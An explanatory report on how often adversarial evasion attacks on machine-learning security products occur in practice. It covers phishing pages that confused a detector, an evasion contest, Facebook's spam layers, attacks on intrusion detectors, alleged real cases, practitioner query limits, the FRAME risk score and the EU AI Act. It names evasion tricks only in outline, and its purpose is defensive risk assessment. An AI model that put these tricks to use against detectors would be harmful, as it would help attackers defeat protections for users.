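The men who got past identity checks in Shanghai and Amsterdam used false pictures and, as far as the records show, did not use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of gradient attacks elsewhere by searching the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when this public collection held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

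This is weak evidence, because a keyword search finds only reports that use the searched words. A journalist may describe a fooled spam filter without calling it evasion. The researchers therefore also asked a leading security company whether its analysts came across adversarial examples in their daily work.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal visitors' passwords. The security company's detector runs several image classifiers on a picture of the page, such as one that identifies logos and another that looks for forms. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. When the score is inconclusive, human analysts look at the page, and the company uses their decisions to improve the detector.

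Apruzzese and colleagues studied imitations of the 40 web domains that phishers copied most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through these pictures for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had found 100, after inspecting about 4,600. Most of the pages they rejected looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

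They then worked out what had confused the detector on each of the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name altered in the logo | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images on top of or beside one another | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
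| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping and stretching make the text in a logo hard for software to read. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none of them requires knowledge of the detector.

The researchers say they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients. An attacker could have used one to decide how far to blur a logo, and the page might look the same as one made by guesswork, so only the attacker would know. They still think it unlikely, because a phisher who succeeds by blurring a logo has no reason to use a harder method.

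A bigger limitation is that the study covered only pages that made the detector uncertain. A good adversarial example produces a confident wrong answer, as in the tests on diagnostic models, so the detector would have passed such a page without showing it to an analyst. The 100 pages therefore show how moderately successful phishers work. Those who fooled the detector completely may have used the same crude tricks, but their pages weren't in the sample.

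### Queries and human effort

A contest in 2021 gives a better view of what a complete success takes. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the underlying code so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, while the page still looked the same to a visitor. They could not see inside the detectors, but they could submit as many pages as they liked and read the exact probabilities. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

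| Place | Queries | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners' attack took two scientists from the security company Kaspersky up to 42 days, or 84 person-days, while the third-placed contestant needed at most 12. The real difference is smaller, since the winners spent part of the time waiting to see how their rivals did. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least effort.

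The winners first planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily and then attack the copies, much as published papers recommend. The contest broke ties by query count, so they dropped this plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred queries. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The contest shows that experts had another method that worked as well with fewer queries, but it does not show that the published method would have failed.

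A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the fourth-place team, which is worrying for a product that gives similar feedback.

### Facebook's four layers

Most products tell an attacker much less. One of the researchers worked at Meta, and their account of how Facebook fights spam is the fullest description of such a system in this literature. A post has to get through four layers:

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a script or bot is performing the action. This blocks the usual black-box attack, which sends many queries in a short time.
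2. **Access.** It checks whether the account is fake or stolen and whether the user obtained permission to post legitimately.
3. **Activity.** It looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts.
4. **Application.** Models examine the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other banned material.

Researchers usually attack models like those in the fourth layer, which Facebook treats as its last line of defence. Facebook also shares information between the layers. If an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, Facebook may reduce the number of posts it can make. A separate stage then chooses a response, such as removing the post, banning the user, showing a puzzle that is hard for bots, or waiting. The same post can therefore get different responses on different days, which makes the feedback used in black-box attacks unreliable.

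The description includes no figures on how much spam each layer stops, and it applies best to bulk spammers. Someone with a genuine account who wants to post one banned picture behaves like any other user, so the first three layers do little and catching the picture depends almost entirely on the content model. An adversarial example would be most useful to that person.

### Detectors of network intrusion

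Feedback is even scarcer in network intrusion detection, where software watches an organisation's traffic for signs of a break-in. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, and newer ones use machine learning to spot unusual activity. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a draft based on papers published since 2022, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that outsiders can hardly use the published attacks on these detectors.

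The model in a typical detector reads a summary of the traffic rather than the traffic itself. Other software produces this summary, describing each exchange between two computers as a row of features, such as its duration, the number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and the length of the longest packet. Many published attacks change these features directly, which an attacker could do only if they were already inside the detector.

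An outsider can change only the packets, and so faces the same problem-space difficulties as malware authors. The altered packets must produce the right features, reach their destination and still do harm. The attacker does not know which features the detector uses and cannot control some of them, such as the size and timing of the target's replies. Other features depend on one another. For example, an exchange with the same number of packets cannot last longer if every gap between packets gets shorter.

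The attacker also can't see whether a change has helped, since alerts go to the organisation's own staff. Some papers assume an attacker who has taken control of the detector and can query it freely. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker would not need gradients, because they could try changes until one worked.

They find three routes that are at least partly practical:

| Route | How it works | Difficulty |
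|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets | With no feedback, the attacker may make the traffic easier to detect |
| Side channels | Infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor load and dropped packets | These signals vary with network load, and long probing risks discovery |
| Substitute model | Train a model on traffic from infected computers and rely on transfer | The published attack assumes access to half of the target's training data |

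They concede that improved versions of all three could be dangerous. "Impractical" in their title therefore fairly describes today's published attacks, but it does not prove that detectors are safe.

The researchers also tested whether regular retraining helps. They built three detectors on a public dataset from 2018 and retrained them every day. Attacks that used full knowledge of the current model made all three much less accurate. When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, every detector was back above 90% accuracy, even with no adversarial examples added to the training data.

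This probably overstates the protection. The test covered three days and detectors that the researchers built themselves, and the attacker relied on a single outdated model. In Google's study of Gmail, retraining from a different random start also cut the attack success rate sharply, but attackers who used many substitute models regained most of the lost success. Retraining hinders a slow attacker more than one who can prepare an attack that works on many versions of the model.

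*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports tests of about 2,200 configurations. A small network with 30 features resisted gradient attacks better than deeper networks with adversarial training. At a large perturbation size (ε = 0.5), attacks on the small network succeeded less than 30% of the time, while the success rate against even the most resistant version of the deeper networks peaked above 50%.

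However, they attribute part of the advantage to a network component whose gradient is exactly zero for negative inputs, which hides the gradient an attacker would follow. The neural networks in the early PDF experiment looked robust for a similar reason until the researchers improved the attack. Before anyone relies on the small network, someone should test it with attacks that do not need its gradient.

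### Eight alleged real cases

MITRE's ATLAS database and many papers describe attacks as "real-world". Raff and colleagues checked how many deserve the label, by which they mean that somebody intended harm to an organisation that did not agree to the attack. They left out cases without a second detailed source and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Eight remained:

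| Case | Who did it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that got malware past Cylance | Security researchers | They published the flaw, and the vendor repaired it |
| Messages that got past one of Proofpoint's spam models | Security researchers | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Exposed data and code of a face recognition service | Outsiders who reported it | An ordinary security lapse that made later attacks possible |
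| Copy of a machine translation service | Academics | It covered one language pair out of more than 5,000 |
| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academics | The patch is conspicuous and may attract attention |
| Sound that fools a speaker verification system | Academics | It needs a known room and a fixed distance |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Criminals | Other identity checks could have prevented much of it |
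| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | A competitor | It needed no machine learning, and Microsoft denied it |

Only two of the eight cases allegedly involved someone outside research taking something from an unwilling victim, and neither required a calculated adversarial example.

Raff and colleagues' choice of cases partly explains this, because they left out attacks that relied on human effort, which may be the most common kind. Some of their objections also concern the attackers' motives, which reveal little about a system's weakness. For example, researchers rather than criminals defeated Cylance's detector, which was good for its customers at the time but did not make the detector any harder to fool.

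The best-documented criminal cases of 2026, the Dutch conviction and the Spanish arrest, fit the same pattern. In their second 2026 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy write that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but they cite a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search.

### What companies fear, and what they let outsiders do

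Surveys of practitioners suggest that few companies worry much about these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In the earliest, most of the 28 companies surveyed did not know how to respond to attacks on their models, and poisoning worried them most. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust. In later studies, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models, and the general view of countermeasures was "Why do so?", though about a third of the developers in one study felt insecure about attacks.

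The consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Neither the incident database nor the phishing study contains evidence that this happened.

Companies have reported some attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which practitioners described real cases of both evasion and poisoning. These are the companies' own reports and do not show how the attackers worked.

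In their own survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their AI systems. About one in seven worked in cybersecurity and a similar number in healthcare. At 4.1% of participants, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which is what a white-box evasion attack needs. At another 34.6%, they had enough access for a black-box attack. The limits on queries matter as much:

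| Queries an outsider may submit | Participants | Black-box evasion attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the 11 published attacks in the comparison need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any company sets a query limit in that range. About 24% of the participants' systems allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000.

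These figures measure opportunity, and an attacker with enough queries may still fail. The figures could also be too low for security products, because Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders. A criminal who buys an antivirus program to study it is a client. The percentages may not hold for companies in general, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts, social media and online communities.

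### Why so few reports

Companies usually can't recognise a gradient attack, so a lack of reported ones is not reassuring. An analyst sees a file or a web page but not the method used to make it, and researchers are still working on forensic tools that can tell a calculated change from a lucky guess. Analysts are also least likely to see the attacks that work best.

This does not show that such attacks are common, since attacks that nobody noticed can't count as evidence either way. A company could reduce this uncertainty by inspecting a random sample of the inputs its model accepted. If analysts found no adversarial pages among 3,000 accepted ones, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 0.1%. But among 300,000 accepted pages, there could still be as many as 300 adversarial ones. The method also works only if the analysts can recognise the attack when they see it.

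Attackers may also change their methods. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos, mentioned earlier for his bet on mass attacks, argued that building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark takes more work than calculating an adversarial example. That is a good explanation of why criminals have had little use for the research so far. But once somebody builds such a tool, others could buy it, as malware authors now buy packers. Attackers' present habits are therefore a reasonable guide to the threat over the next year, but a poor guide to the threats a hospital scanner will face over ten years of use.

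### How to judge a product

A buyer can start with the attacker rather than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The buyer can then combine that likelihood with the potential damage to assess the risk and decide whether a defence is worth its price. They also recommend stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system and can do to it, instead of using the labels "white-box" and "black-box", which researchers use inconsistently.

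For three of the products discussed earlier, the answers might look like this:

| | Malware detector | Remote identity check | Scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A ransomware gang | A fraudster who wants an account | A clinic that profits from a diagnosis |
| Access | Can buy the product and test files in private | Controls the phone and its camera | Takes the picture |
| Cheap method | Disguise the file with a packer | Inject a false video | Bill for a more expensive treatment |
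| Other barriers | Monitoring of running programs, backups | Document checks, limits on new accounts | A radiologist, a second test |
| Harm | Work stops, data is lost | Stolen money | Needless or missed treatment |

The row for other barriers often decides where money is best spent. Take an organisation that receives 200 targeted phishing messages a year. Its detector misses 10% of them, staff fall for 20% of those that get through, and each success costs €50,000. The expected loss is

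$$200 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 50{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

euros a year. A more robust detector that misses only 5% would save €100,000. A login procedure that makes a stolen password useless in most cases, and so cuts the 20% to 5%, would save €150,000. These figures are invented, and with others the detector would be the better investment. But the buyer cannot make the comparison at all with nothing more than the detector's success rate against an attack.

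The same reasoning applies to tests, because a test of the model alone would miss two attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues mention. In one, researchers altered a picture so that it showed something else after the software had shrunk it to the size the model needed. The model correctly labelled what the shrunken picture showed. In the other, cars stopped for projected human figures with no depth. The recognition system behaved as its developers intended, since they had designed it to give priority to anything shaped like a person.

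A useful test therefore measures how often an attack on the complete product achieves its goal, such as running malware, getting into an account, or causing a patient to receive the wrong treatment. Testers should try simple tricks before calculated attacks and should have the same access as a real attacker. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks succeeded every time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but at most 33% of the time when that knowledge had realistic gaps.

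To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, testers need about 300 independent attempts that all fail. They also need to repeat the test after major updates, because retraining can make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to handle correctly.

### What a risk score can establish

Shapira and colleagues built FRAME to automate much of this judgement. The owner of a system chooses one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about the system, the attacker's access and the harm that different failures would cause. For each type of attack, FRAME then combines how feasible it is (F), how often it succeeded in published papers (R) and how much damage it would do (I). For an attack that somebody can carry out only digitally, the score is

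$$S = 10 \times F \times R \times I$$

with a maximum of 10. In one example, the system ranks product reviews in an online shop, and the attacker is someone who poses as a buyer. The greatest threat was an attacker who submits variations of a review and watches which ones rise in the list. It scored 5.984.

FRAME can also adjust an attack's score to account for a defence. If an attack still succeeds 30% of the time after adversarial training, FRAME multiplies its score by 0.3. In the shop example, this lowered the attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795 and moved it from first place to fourth.

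This adjustment appears to count the success rate twice, since the original score already includes it. Suppose F and I are both 1 and the attack succeeded 60% of the time before the defence, which gives a score of 6.0. If training cuts the success rate to 30%, the risk has halved and the new score should be 3.0, but the formula gives 1.8. If training had no effect and the success rate stayed at 60%, the formula would still lower the score to 3.6, so the product could appear safer even though its risk had not changed.

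FRAME rescales feasibility between the easiest and the hardest attack on its list. If it does this separately for each system, as the description suggests, the easiest attack gets the highest value even when every attack is difficult. In that case, a buyer could use the scores to rank the threats to one product, but not to compare two products. The questionnaire also lacked a question about how many queries an attack needs, and the experts who reviewed it asked the researchers to add one.

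Most importantly, the success rates come from papers, so a score for the road-sign attacks would have reflected their success against research models, not their usual failure on commercial cars. To test FRAME on six real systems, Shapira and colleagues asked the systems' owners whether they agreed with its top threats and asked three experts to rate the results. The experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10, but they had seen FRAME's answers first, and nobody attacked the systems to check the ranking. A score of 1.8 is a structured opinion about where to look first, not a probability or an estimate of loss.

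### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union is starting to require by law that some critical products resist attack. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their time in use. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. The article requires measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

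Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no particular defence, so a company could meet its cybersecurity requirement partly through safeguards in the system around the model. Article 13 may be more useful to buyers, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested it.

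The classification in the 2024 Act does not follow the evidence on attacks very closely:

| Use | Treatment in the Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, such as a watch-list camera | High-risk where the law permits it | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric verification that only confirms a claimed identity | Excluded from the biometric high-risk category | – |
| AI in medical devices | High-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product | 2 August 2028 |
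| Components used solely for cybersecurity | Not regarded as safety components of critical infrastructure | – |

The original Act set earlier dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amending law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older scan reader that never had to meet Article 15.

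The Act's high-risk duties generally don't cover ordinary malware detectors or the identity checks that banks run on new customers, although outsiders have defeated both kinds of product in real use. The exclusion for identity checks is narrow. If a bank's system also searches each new face against a list of known fraudsters, confirming identity is no longer its only purpose, and the bank would need to check whether the exclusion still applies. Other laws also set security duties for these products. Where Article 15 does not apply, a buyer can still write its requirements into the contract and ask which attacks the vendor tested, what access the testers had and how often the attacks succeeded against the complete product.
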